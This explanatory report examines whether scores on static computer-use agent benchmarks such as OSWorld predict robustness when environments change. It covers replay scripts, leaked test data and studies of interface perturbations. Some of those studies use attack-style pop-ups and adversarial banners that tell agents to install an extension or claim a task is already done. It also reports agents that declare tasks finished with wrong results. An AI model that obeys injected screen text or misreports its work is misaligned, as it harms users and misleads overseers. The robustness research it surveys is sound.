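# Why performance on static agent benchmarks may not predict robustness in dynamic, changing environments

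## What is a static computer-use benchmark, and what does its score report?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that completes tasks by operating a graphical interface. It looks at the screen, moves the mouse, clicks and types, and many such agents can also run code or terminal commands. Computer-use agents are appealing because they can in principle use any program a person can, without anyone first writing software to connect the agent to it.

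Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed lists of tasks with a method for grading each result, to compare computer-use agents. Most computer-use benchmarks are static, meaning that each task starts from the same prepared state every time and only the agent changes anything on the machine after that. An environment is dynamic if it can change during a task for reasons other than the agent's actions. Ordinary working computers are dynamic. For example, a colleague might edit a shared spreadsheet, a login session might expire, or an update notice might cover the button the agent was about to click. An agent is robust to the extent that it keeps succeeding when such changes leave the task solvable.

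Developers usually publish scores on static benchmarks when they release a model. Whether those scores are good evidence of robustness depends first on what they measure.

### The agent's cycle

An agent receives an instruction and a screenshot, reasons about what to do, and issues an action, such as a click on a point on the screen. It then waits for the software to respond and looks at a new screenshot. This loop repeats until the agent declares the task finished or runs out of steps. A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from the starting state to the final grade.

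The agent sees the screen only when it takes a screenshot, so each click is based on a slightly old view. On a static benchmark this delay is harmless, because the screen doesn't change between the screenshot and the click.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, set this loop out formally for what has become one of the most popular computer-use benchmarks. They treat a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions by someone who cannot see everything. The computer has a state s, which includes files and settings that no screenshot shows. The agent gets an observation of that state and picks an action a. A transition function T then gives the next state:

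s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t))

The next state depends on the current state and the agent's action, and on nothing else. The mathematics would allow other influences, for instance by making the next state partly random, but Xie and colleagues left them out. A dynamic environment needs a further term:

s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t), e(t))

Here e(t) stands for whatever other people, websites and background programs did in the meantime. An agent that understands the software and knows the state can predict the next screen under the first equation, but under the second it has to look at the screen, and it may have to recheck what it has already read.

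### One task from start to finish

OSWorld consists of 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, in programs such as Chrome, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. According to the project page, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, evaluators may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, and many therefore report results on 361.

In one of the simpler tasks, the user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big to click and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit." Before the agent sees anything, the benchmark software reads the task's configuration file and starts a virtual machine (a simulated computer) from a snapshot, which is a complete saved copy of the machine at one moment. The software then copies over any files the task needs and opens the right program. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the benchmark and found that the spreadsheet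 in this task opens at a zoom level of 260%. The zoom level is the same for every agent on every attempt.

The agent might then find the zoom bar at the bottom of the window, click nearer its left end, wait, and check that the cells have shrunk. It controls the mouse and keyboard by writing short lines of Python, and it can also answer WAIT, DONE, or FAIL. FAIL is the correct answer to the 30 tasks that Xie and colleagues deliberately made impossible. In their own 2024 experiments, they stopped each run after 15 steps.

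After the agent issues DONE, a grader, which is a program or model, determines whether the run succeeded. In OSWorld, the grader is a script. The benchmark software first does some cleanup, such as saving an open file. One function then fetches the relevant part of the final state from the virtual machine, and another compares it with what the task required. For the zoom task, Epoch AI found that the script checks only that the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that shrank the sheet to an unreadable 10% would pass.

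Most of the work on OSWorld went into setting up and scoring its tasks. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on the tasks and wrote 134 evaluation functions. This work makes the tests repeatable, so two agents tested months apart are given the same spreadsheet at the same zoom level.

The script checks only the final state, so a run full of wrong turns scores the same as a clean one if both end correctly. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) split more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used language models to judge whether agents met each one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on that measure, against 83.4% on OSWorld. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them is not the share of tasks the agent finished by luck. The path matters more when the environment can change, because a detour that wouldn't affect the result on a static machine gives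 a live one more time to change.

An OSWorld score of 80%, then, means something quite specific. On this list of tasks, from these starting states, on machines that nobody else was using, the agent left the computer in a state the scripts accepted about four times in five. (The scripts can also give partial credit on some tasks.)

### From 12% to 90%

When Xie and colleagues released OSWorld in April 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%. The people were computer science students who had not seen the tasks or the software before, so 72.36% reflects how well competent newcomers do, not the best that people can do. The best model was GPT-4 working from the accessibility tree, a text listing of the buttons and fields on the screen. No model working from screenshots alone got above 5.80%. Xie and colleagues also recorded that models had trouble with unexpected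 application windows, even though the benchmark was not built to produce surprises.

In July 2025 XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind the benchmark, repaired many of the tasks and released the result as OSWorld-Verified. The lab also keeps a list of verified results. Developers must either let the lab run their agent or, if the lab trusts their institution, submit full records of the runs. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the list as of August 7, 2026. The first entry above the 2024 human figure dates from December 2025, when a system from the company Simular reached 72.6% by making ten attempts at each task and choosing among them. By August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 83.4%, each with a single attempt per task and without using code or the accessibility tree. A system from the company Intelligence Indeed, which can issue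 code as well as clicks, led the list at 90.2%. The list has no scores for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra because it predates them.

Developers' own figures, which R&D World (2026) collected from launch documents in June, are close to the verified ones. Anthropic reported 85.0% for Fable 5, one point below the verified result, and OpenAI reported 78.7% for GPT-5.5. More recent announcements often use OSWorld 2.0, which Epoch AI describes as a separate and harder benchmark. The 72.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is therefore not directly comparable with these scores.

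Small gaps between scores on the list deserve little weight. The 2.6-point gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5, each of which attempted the tasks once, comes to about nine tasks out of 361. Holo3, one of the few models run more than once, had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across two runs.

### What the tasks require

Epoch AI's review is the most useful guide to what these scores measure. One reviewer sorted every task by what it required and whether it worked, and a second reviewer checked a random sample.

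Most of the tasks are short. The median task needs six actions, about 12% need more than twenty, and only 5% need more than fifty. A run of six actions leaves the environment little time to change, so even on a busy office machine, most of the tasks would be over before anything changed. An agent that works for an hour is far more exposed to such changes.

Many of the tasks also require little use of the screen. About 15% require only a terminal, and in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with Python scripts. For example, to fill every blank cell in a range with the value above it, a person would drag and copy, but an agent can find out which file is open and rewrite it with a script. A pop-up would not obstruct an agent that isn't looking at the window, but a script that works from an old copy of the file could overwrite whatever a colleague had just typed. Two agents with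 the same score may therefore be vulnerable to quite different kinds of change, depending on how they completed the tasks.

About 10% of the tasks contain serious errors, a rate that Epoch AI considers normal for AI benchmarks. In one task, the stored answer to a calculation is 24.93, but the reviewers got 25.27. In another, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script also requires pickup and return at noon, which the user never requested. Errors like these fail correct work, while the lax zoom script passes bad work, so their effects on the score partly cancel. High scores are also hard to interpret, because if a tenth of the tasks are defective, even a flawless agent might not score much above 90%. XLANG Lab has kept correcting tasks, so the share of defective ones may have fallen.

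Ambiguous tasks are harder to count. One task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on several slides left, right or center, and Epoch AI's two reviewers could not agree on whether the instruction was clear enough to follow. An agent can lose points on such a task even if it controls the mouse perfectly.

Finally, about 10% of OSWorld's tasks rely on live data from the internet. One asks for the cheapest hotel in New York for next weekend, and its script looks for particular elements at exact positions in the TripAdvisor page, so a redesign of the site would make the task unsolvable. Xie and colleagues anticipated some of these changes, and their scripts fetch the current value of some facts, such as a researcher's citation count, at grading time. XLANG Lab also repairs tasks after websites change. OSWorld is therefore close to static, but not completely. Most of the change happens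 between evaluations weeks or months apart, and nobody deliberately changes a hotel's price while the agent is comparing hotels.

### What researchers mean by "dynamic"

That difference in timing is easy to lose, because researchers use "static" and "dynamic" for several different things.

"Static" sometimes means that a benchmark uses recordings instead of working software. Mind2Web, an older benchmark, consists of saved demonstrations of people using websites. The evaluator shows the agent a recorded page and checks whether its next step matches what the person did. Xie and colleagues call such demonstrations static and point out that this grading penalizes an agent for taking a different correct route. OSWorld is not static in this sense, because its programs respond to the agent's actions.

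Other researchers use "dynamic" to mean that starting conditions vary from run to run. AndroidWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate Android phones, has the word in its title for this reason. Its software fills in new task details each time, so one run might involve a different contact or date from the last, which guards against memorized answers. During a run, though, the phone changes only when the agent acts on it.

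Tests on live websites are also called dynamic. *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* (2025) describes WebVoyager, a set of tasks on 15 real websites, as "highly dynamic." Real sites do change, occasionally during a run, but the evaluator does not control when this happens and usually keeps no record of it, so it is hard to tell whether a change caused an agent's failure.

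The remaining sense of "dynamic" is change during a run, which is the sense that matters for robustness. For example, an evaluator might change a delivery address after the agent has read it, or put a dialog box over the form the agent is filling in. A change that an evaluator introduces on purpose is called a perturbation. A benchmark can be dynamic in all the other senses without including any perturbations. From here on, "dynamic" refers to change during a run, so OSWorld counts as static.

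### Three predictions from one score

Suppose an agent scores 80% on a static benchmark, and a company wants to know how it will perform on machines that other people are using. The company is asking about the benchmark's predictive validity, which is how well its results forecast results in the setting that matters. The 80% could support any of three forecasts, and one can be wrong without the others being wrong.

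The boldest forecast is that an agent that scores 80% on the static benchmark will also succeed about 80% of the time in the changing environment. A more modest forecast is that agents with higher static scores will still outperform agents with lower ones. Researchers measure this with a rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two tests agree on the order of the same agents. The third forecast is about retention, the share of its clean score that an agent keeps under perturbation. The clean score is the agent's success rate on the same tasks without perturbations. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% has a retention of 60/80, or 0.75.

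Three invented agents show how the forecasts come apart.

| Agent | Clean score | Score under perturbation | Points lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 20 | 0.75 |
| B | 70% | 56% | 14 | 0.80 |
| C | 50% | 45% | 5 | 0.90 |

The clean scores rank the three agents correctly, with a rank correlation of 1, but they are wrong about the level of performance for all three, and badly wrong for A. They are also a misleading guide to retention, because the agent with the highest clean score keeps the smallest share of it. A is still the best agent for the job, but the table suggests that progress on static benchmarks is not making agents sturdier.

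If every agent kept the same fraction of its clean score in a changing environment (its retention), the agents' order would not change. A weaker agent overtakes a stronger one only when the ratio of its retention to the stronger agent's exceeds the ratio of the stronger agent's clean score to its own. For agents with clean scores of 80% and 40%, the weaker would need more than twice the retention of the stronger, which would be hard to achieve. For Fable 5 at 86.0% and Opus 5 at 83.4%, the required ratio is only about 1.03. If Fable 5 kept 0.80 of its score and Opus 5 kept 0.83 (both numbers are made up), Opus 5 would come out ahead, 69.2% to 68.8%. So a static score may well separate strong agents from weak ones in a changing environment and still be a poor way to choose among the leaders.

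The top models now have nearly the same score on some tests. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a set of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint on which three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, all score 98%. The tie doesn't show which of the three would cope best with an interruption. Most of the few points that models lose on these tasks come from misreading values on the screen, and the models usually report the work as done anyway.

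Retention does not measure how good an agent is. An agent that drops from 10% to 9% has a retention of 0.90 but fails almost every task. When the clean score is low, a few tasks can change the ratio a lot, and chance can even push it above 1. Retention also compares two averages, so a value of 0.75 does not mean that the agent solved three quarters of the tasks it had solved before, since it may have lost some and gained others. A retention figure is therefore best read alongside the two scores it is calculated from.

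All of this assumes one attempt per task. Some evaluators instead report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If an agent has a 60% chance on every task and its attempts are independent, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. An agent that always solves 60 out of 100 tasks and never solves the other 40 scores 60% on both measures. The gap between the two measures depends on how much of an agent's failure is due to chance.

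Simular's entries on Yutori's list show how much extra attempts can raise a score. With GPT-5 as the underlying model, its system scored 62.6% with one attempt per task and 69.9% when it made ten and picked one. Its pass@10 would be at least 69.9%, because pass@k also counts tasks where one attempt succeeded but the system picked another that failed. Extra attempts are easy to make on a benchmark, where the evaluator can restore the snapshot and give the agent an untouched machine each time. In real use, an agent that emails the wrong customer can't undo the mistake by restoring a snapshot.

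## How much of a static score depends on every run starting the same way?

A static benchmark restores the same snapshot before every attempt, so a sequence of clicks that solved a task once will solve it again. An agent that had stored those clicks could pass by replaying them, without looking at the screen.

Changes between runs are milder than changes during a run but still worth testing. An agent that can't handle a relocated button at the start of a task is unlikely to handle one that moves halfway through.

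### A script that never looks at the screen

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, saved the clicks, taps and keystrokes from a successful run by a leading model on each task. Their agent, a script of about one megabyte, replayed these actions in order without observing the screen.

D'Oro and colleagues tried this on OSWorld, MobileWorld, and their own benchmark, DigiWorld, in which the starting conditions vary. They used only 96 of MobileWorld's 201 tasks in Android apps, because the others needed outside services they couldn't access, ran unreliably on their machines, or were broken. The recordings came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on OSWorld and DigiWorld, and from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on MobileWorld.

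| Benchmark | Starting state | Model that made the recordings | Replay script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Fixed | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | Fixed | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Varies | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The half-point lead on OSWorld comes to about two tasks and means little, but it is surprising that a script with no view of the screen matched a leading model at all. On DigiWorld, the script still passed some simple navigation tasks, such as logging out or opening the contacts list, where the right button is always in the same place. It failed almost every task that depended on the data, such as searching or filtering.

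### Why the script's score equals pass@k

The result follows from the transition rule for static benchmarks, s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t)). Suppose a recorded run started in state s(0), took the actions a(0), a(1) and so on, and ended in a state the grader accepted. The replay starts in the same s(0) and takes the same a(0), so it reaches the same s(1). The same holds for every later step, so the replay ends in the same final state and the grader accepts it again.

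Now suppose that the original agent solves a task with probability p, and that the researchers record k independent attempts. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. If at least one succeeds, the script has a working sequence to repeat, and it passes every time. Its chance of passing the task is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

This is also the agent's pass@k on that task. Averaging over the tasks shows that, in a deterministic test, a replay script's expected score is exactly the pass@k of the agent it copies, as D'Oro and colleagues prove. Because (1 − p)^k is never larger than 1 − p, the script's expected score is at least as high as the agent's in one attempt. It is higher if k is more than 1 and the agent solves at least one task only some of the time.

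Here is an invented benchmark with four tasks.

| Task | Agent, one attempt | Script from 5 attempts | Script from 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| B | 50% | 96.9% | 100.0% |
| C | 10% | 41.0% | 99.5% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 37.5% | 59.5% | 74.9% |

The script gains most of its advantage on tasks B and C. It gains little on task A, which the agent nearly always solves anyway, and nothing on task D, where there is no success to record. With more attempts, the average approaches 75%, and it would approach 100% if the agent had any chance of solving task D. D'Oro and colleagues conclude that anyone can solve a static benchmark, to whatever precision they like, by running an agent enough times and keeping the successes.

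Real agents have many tasks like B and C. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld and found that an agent that solves a task once may fail it the next time, even with the same model. They studied three sources of this inconsistency: chance events during the run, ambiguous instructions, and variation in the agent's approach. Simular's system gained about seven points when it could choose among ten attempts, and a script built from those attempts should gain at least as much.

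A pass@k score on a static benchmark therefore measures how well a blind script could do. D'Oro and colleagues consider pass@k the wrong measure for computer use altogether, because it comes from code generation, where a programmer can discard failed attempts without harm.

The proof assumes a perfectly deterministic environment, but OSWorld is not fully deterministic. Some of its tasks rely on live web data, and a recorded click can miss its target if a program loads a second late. D'Oro and colleagues saw small mismatches of this kind, but the script still scored at least as high as the model.

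### Do agents pass static tests from memory?

The replay experiment shows that memory is enough to pass a static test, but not that Claude Opus 4.6 passed OSWorld that way. The recordings come from earlier runs in which Claude solved the tasks while looking at the screen.

A model could score 70% on a static benchmark by remembering the clicks or by reading each screen afresh, and the score doesn't show which. D'Oro and colleagues therefore overreach when they write that static benchmarks are "largely measuring whether the correct action sequence is known." Their more careful statement is that the score mixes ability with whatever exposure to the tasks the model had in training. They also say that static benchmarks contain well-designed tasks that test real capabilities, but that the environments need rebuilding.

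Their own results are some evidence against pure memorization. Claude scored 45.7% on DigiWorld without demonstrations, in apps that the researchers had built for the purpose and in combinations of data and layout that it is unlikely to have seen before. The 25-point gap between this score and Claude's 70.6% on OSWorld can't be attributed simply to varied starting conditions, because one benchmark uses phone apps and the other desktop programs, and DigiWorld's tasks may simply be harder. D'Oro and colleagues did not run OSWorld's own tasks from many different starting states, which would test the effect directly.

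For coding agents, there is better evidence that familiarity inflates scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) discusses MaxxBench, a benchmark by Lo and Lo that makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 existing programming tasks. The reported scores on the modified tasks are 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points lower than on the originals. Some base models (models that have had only the first stage of training) also reproduced whole benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Part of the drop could be because the changes made the tasks harder, but the reproduced answers are difficult to explain without leaked test data.

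It is unclear how much of this carries over to computer use. A model probably gains less from having seen a click than from having seen a line of code, because the code works wherever someone pastes it, while a click at a particular point on the screen is useless at another window size. A model could still remember which menu a task needs, or what its grader checks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper on OSWorld's harder successor, warns in its limitations that agents may over time learn to exploit quirks of the benchmark's self-hosted environments, but it gives no measurement of this.

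Developers also sometimes add memory on purpose. *EchoPath* (2026) examines agents that store a successful procedure and replay it when the same job comes up again. This is attractive because calling a model at every step is slow and expensive, and much office work is repetitive. Such an agent could do very well on a static benchmark for the same reason the replay script does, but its score would be little help in predicting how it performs after someone redesigns the form.

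### Changing the data, the theme and the starting screen

DigiWorld makes replay fail by varying several things at once. It consists of 15 Android apps that imitate email, banking, food delivery and similar services, with 387 task templates such as "Send $<amount> to <recipient>." Before a run, the benchmark software fills in the task's details and picks a set of data, a visual theme and a starting screen. Each app has about ten options for each of these three, which makes more than 3.2 million configurations across the benchmark.

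D'Oro and colleagues then measured how much each kind of variation matters. They took pairs of configurations that differed in only one respect, such as the theme, and calculated the gap between the agent's success rates on the two. Their measure of instability is the average absolute gap.

| What varies | Example | Average gap, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Task details | $50 to Alice, or $200 to Bob | 0.186 |
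| Data | 3 contacts, or 50 | 0.171 |
| Theme | Light, or dark | 0.161 |
| Starting screen | Home, or settings | 0.144 |

When only the theme differed, Claude's success rates were on average 16 percentage points apart. For the three main models (Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro), the average differences ranged from 9 to 21 points, and no single kind of variation was the worst for all three. The differences also depended heavily on the app. Claude's figure for themes was 5 points in one of the shopping apps and 31 points in the video app.

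Instability includes gains as well as losses. If an agent scores 16 points higher in dark mode on half the tasks and 16 points lower on the other half, its instability is 0.16, but its overall score is the same in both modes, so its retention is 1.

Luck also produces gaps. If an agent has a 90% chance of success under both themes and gets three runs with each, the two observed success rates will still differ by 15 points on average. In an appendix, D'Oro and colleagues estimate that at three runs per configuration, luck explains nearly all the variation between configurations of the same task, and that the true effect of the environment has a standard deviation of only about 5 points. The same appendix reports that about 68% of configurations had a success rate of zero and about 32% had a success rate of 100%, which is hard to reconcile with luck deciding so many runs. The range of 0.09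 to 0.21 is probably best treated as an upper limit on how much changing one of these things affects an agent.

Random combinations can also produce nonsense, such as a $200 payment from a wallet that holds $100. DigiWorld's software therefore checks every configuration in advance. It confirms that the records a task mentions exist, that the task is possible, and that the starting state doesn't already satisfy the grader.

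This check is one of five design principles that D'Oro and colleagues propose for computer-use benchmarks under the name PRISM:

- Privileged verification: the grader inspects the app's internal data, not screenshots.
- Realistic environments: the apps look and behave like real ones.
- Integrity-checked configurations: software confirms that each starting state makes sense.
- Sandboxed execution: the test needs no outside services and resets exactly.
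- Multifactorial variability: several things vary independently of one another.

DigiWorld's designers rated ten existing benchmarks on five principles, and none met all five. OSWorld got full marks for verification, realism and sandboxing, partial marks for integrity and none for variability. The sandboxing mark looks generous, given how many OSWorld tasks depended on live websites. DigiWorld met all five principles, but its designers also wrote them.

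### Changing only the appearance

DigiWorld's themes are one example of a simpler test, which changes only the look or wording of the software and keeps the data and task the same. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) built six small apps for this kind of test, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop. It gave seven agents 15 easy tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list, in eight versions of the apps. One version was the default, and the others had either a dark theme, a black-and-white theme, a hard-to-read script font, German text, long descriptions, misleading descriptions, or adversarial text such as a banner saying the task was already complete. The whole study took more than 10,000 runs.

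Its best-known result is that the success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 63% to 4% across versions of the apps, counting only the tasks it solved in at least one version. Over all 15 tasks, Kimi-VL's success rate ranged from 29% to 2%, and it was 21% on the default apps. The stronger models' average success rates hardly changed.

| Agent | Default apps | Worst changed version | Retention |
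|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 79% (German; misleading text) | 1.01 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 69% (dark theme) | 0.92 |
| UI-TARS | 41% | 5% (dark theme) | 0.12 |
| Kimi-VL | 21% | 2% (German; adversarial text) | 0.10 |

GPT-4o did slightly better on average on every changed version than on the default one, but its results on individual tasks varied more. When asked to forward a message, GPT-4o succeeded 7% of the time on the default apps and 43% of the time with the script font, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranged from 20% with the dark theme to 100% with long descriptions. Some of these percentages come from only a few runs, so luck may explain part of the spread.

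The collapse of UI-TARS, a small model built for operating interfaces, depended on screen resolution. In a separate test of resolutions, it succeeded 6% of the time with the dark theme at 1920 by 1080 pixels and 61% of the time at 1280 by 720. With the default theme, it did slightly better at the higher resolution. A benchmark that fixes both the theme and the resolution can't measure how the two interact.

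GPT-4o probably held steady because it received the accessibility tree along with the screenshot, as did every agent in the study except UI-TARS. The tree lists buttons as text, so switching to a dark theme changes it little. In a follow-up on basic tasks, GPT-4o succeeded every time with the tree and at most 11% of the time without it. Today's leaders on the OSWorld list are far more capable, but they work from screenshots alone, so GPT-4o's result is weak evidence about them.

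In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) compared the two kinds of input directly. They recreated three websites (an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop) in six designs each, most of them modeled on successive eras of the web. The oldest designs may have the search box at the bottom of the page and no table of contents, and one modern design of the shop has pop-up advertisements. The content stays the same, and each of 231 goals appears in all six designs, for 1,386 tasks in total. People completed 97.1% of the tasks in every design, so none of the designs seriously hinders people.

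The agents were small open models, and their scores were low throughout. When Qwen-3 VL 8B worked from the page's HTML, its success rate stayed between 20.4% and 27.8% across the six designs. When it worked from screenshots with labels on the clickable elements, its success rate ranged from 2.6% on the oldest design to 21.4% on the fourth. With plain screenshots it hardly ever succeeded, so the narrow range there (0.3% to 1.3%) doesn't show that it was robust to the redesigns. Ishmam and Marino think that redesigns affect visual agents more because they change the look of a page far more than the code beneath it.

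### Learning from one version

Training an agent on a single version of a site can make it worse on the others. Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B, a text-only model, on successful runs from the oldest of six designs, then tested it on all six.

| Training | Design 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Design 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
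| Designs 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on design 1, the oldest, raised the model's score by one point on that design but lowered it by nine on design 5. An evaluator who tested only on design 1 would have recorded a small improvement. Training on five designs raised the score on all six, including the one left out of training. These results are the clearest sign in these studies that a better score on a fixed environment can come with worse performance elsewhere, and that variety in training helps.

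The pattern is less clear for a variant of the same model that reasons at length before it acts. Training on design 1 halved its score even on design 1, from 29.1% to 14.6%, so the training itself hurt this variant, regardless of the design.

An agent can also learn without any change to its model, by writing down procedures that worked and reusing them. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether such procedures, called skills, still work after a software update. It has 355 tasks for three systems: GitLab, which programmers use to manage projects; Magento, which runs online shops; and WordPress, which manages websites. Agents learned skills on an old version and then attempted the same tasks on a newer one. GitLab went from a 2019 release to a 2023 one, and WordPress from one visual theme to another. The researchers kept the relevant data the same and checked by hand that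 every task remained solvable.

They compared four methods of learning skills, each with three underlying models: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Method | Old version | New version | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI | 53.7% | 41.8% | 0.78 |
| AWM | 50.1% | 41.3% | 0.82 |
| WALT | 46.8% | 41.2% | 0.88 |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1% | 17.8% | 0.51 |

Chen and colleagues also changed the pages' styling and underlying code, but not their functions. This lowered ASI's score to 48.8% on the old version and 33.2% on the new version. The largest losses came when a dialog box blocked the page during the run. In that case, ASI scored 15.8% on the new version.

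Agents using ASI rarely called on their learned skills. They used one 0.18 times per task on the old version and 0.10 times on the new one, so most tasks involved no skill that could have failed. Much of the loss must therefore have a cause other than broken skills, perhaps that the newer software is harder for any agent to use. Including an agent without skills in the main comparison would have helped to settle this.

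Chen and colleagues also tried a remedy that left the stored skills unchanged but had the agent check, before each step, which of its candidate actions the current page would allow. With GPT-5 mini, this raised ASI's average success rate across all conditions from 37.9% to 41.3%. On the new version with no other changes, the gain was only half a point, from 42.8% to 43.3%. The check evidently does little for an agent that has gone to the wrong page.

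The records of failed runs on Magento are consistent with that. One task asked for the total payment of the last five completed orders. On the old version, the agent went to the list of orders and gave the right total in five steps. On the new version, it reported an outdated figure in a single step, without finding the page where the orders now were. In another run, where the researchers had instead altered the page code, a menu for filtering orders by status had become a table header, and the agent kept trying to select from it until it ran out of steps. Of the ten tasks that ASI no longer completed once the page code was altered, nine ended at the step limit, compared with six of the thirteen it no longer completed on the new version. A wrong total is harder to notice than a run that hits the step limit, because the agent appears to have finished the task.

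## How do agents cope with pop-ups, lost focus and network failures?

Some changes during a run interrupt the agent's task without altering it. For example, a pop-up appears, another window takes the focus (so typed text goes to the wrong program), or a web page fails to load. The user still wants the same thing and what the agent has already read is still true, so the agent only needs to notice the interruption, deal with it and carry on.

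Researchers have tested how agents cope with interruptions like these on desktops, phones and websites. Retention ranges from 0.05 to 1.00, and much of that range comes from which interruption the researchers chose and how they scored the runs.

### Nine disturbances on the desktop

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied nine everyday disturbances to each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, producing 3,321 disturbed tasks. Five change what the agent sees: a pop-up, a lower resolution, red stars scattered over the screen, a line of subtitles, and an extra application window. Two imitate slips by someone at the same machine: a stray click on a button and a shortcut that minimizes every window. The last two, a dead internet connection and a locked screen, are in place before the agent starts.

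The table gives results for seven of the nine models in the study. The disturbed score is the average over the nine disturbances. (The averages that Sun and colleagues print are slightly higher, because they include the clean score.)

| Model | Clean score | Disturbed score | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.2% | 18.1% | 0.75 |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.4% | 16.4% | 0.73 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 16.2% | 12.8% | 0.79 |
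| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.0% | 7.1% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 5.6% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 3.5% | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.53 |

All of these agents are very weak by current standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 16 tasks under clean conditions, so its retention of 0.53 reflects a loss of seven or eight tasks. The UI-TARS models solved more tasks, so their retention figures are more reliable.

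For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, three disturbances did most of the damage. Pop-ups cut its score to 10.3%, the locked screen to 10.5% and the lower resolution to 11.7%, while none of the other six took it below 19%. Those three are also the least like ordinary interruptions:

- Sun and colleagues took the design of their pop-ups from research on attacks. By default, a pop-up fills a quarter of the screen and tells the agent to click at a given position to install an extension. The test software paints it onto the screenshot, so there is no real window to close, and a click on its OK button lands on whatever is underneath.
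- The lower resolution also affects only the screenshot, which shrinks to 960 by 540 pixels while the desktop stays at 1920 by 1080. An agent that reads the right position off the smaller picture will click in the wrong place unless something scales the position back up.
- The locked screen needs a password, and the UI-TARS models didn't have it.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B averaged 21.8% over the remaining six disturbances, for a retention of 0.90. That is probably a fairer estimate of how much everyday interruptions reduce this model's performance. A little of the remaining loss is also not due to the model, because the lost connection makes some web tasks impossible.

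Visual noise also affects some agents more than others. *RealGUINoise* (2026) reports that, relative to their clean scores, it lowered Claude Computer Use's score by 6.6% and that of Browser-Use, which reads a page's underlying code as well as screenshots, by 41.4%. Access to a page's structure evidently doesn't guarantee robustness, although the accessibility tree seemed to protect GPT-4o when only an app's theme changed.

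### Dialogs and crashes on a phone

*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses more realistic interruptions, because the agent's response affects what happens next. The benchmark has 152 tasks in eight Android apps, including ones for shopping, maps and video. While the agent works, the test software might show a low-battery warning, drop the Wi-Fi connection, crash the app or request permission to use the phone's location. If the agent refuses the location request, the app closes. If it accepts, the settings page opens, and the agent has to find its way back.

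| Model | Uninterrupted | Interrupted | Retention | Tasks lost | Tasks gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% | 0.85 | 32 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 60.5% | 0.88 | 35 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1% | 46.1% | 0.67 | 49 | 14 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7% | 39.5% | 0.78 | 40 | 23 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9% | 27.0% | 0.45 | 55 | 5 |

The last two columns follow from D-GARA's robust success rate, the share of tasks solved without interruption that the agent also solved with one. GPT-4o's rate is 66.7%, well below its retention of 0.88, because with interruptions it failed 35 tasks it had solved without them and solved 22 it had failed.

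An interruption rarely makes a task easier, so most of GPT-4o's 22 gains must come from ordinary inconsistency between runs. The same inconsistency presumably caused many of its 35 losses, yet all of them count as effects of the interruptions in the robust success rate. A second uninterrupted run of every task would have shown how many of the losses would have happened anyway. AgentCPM-GUI-8B lost 55 tasks and gained five, so there is little doubt that the interruptions were responsible.

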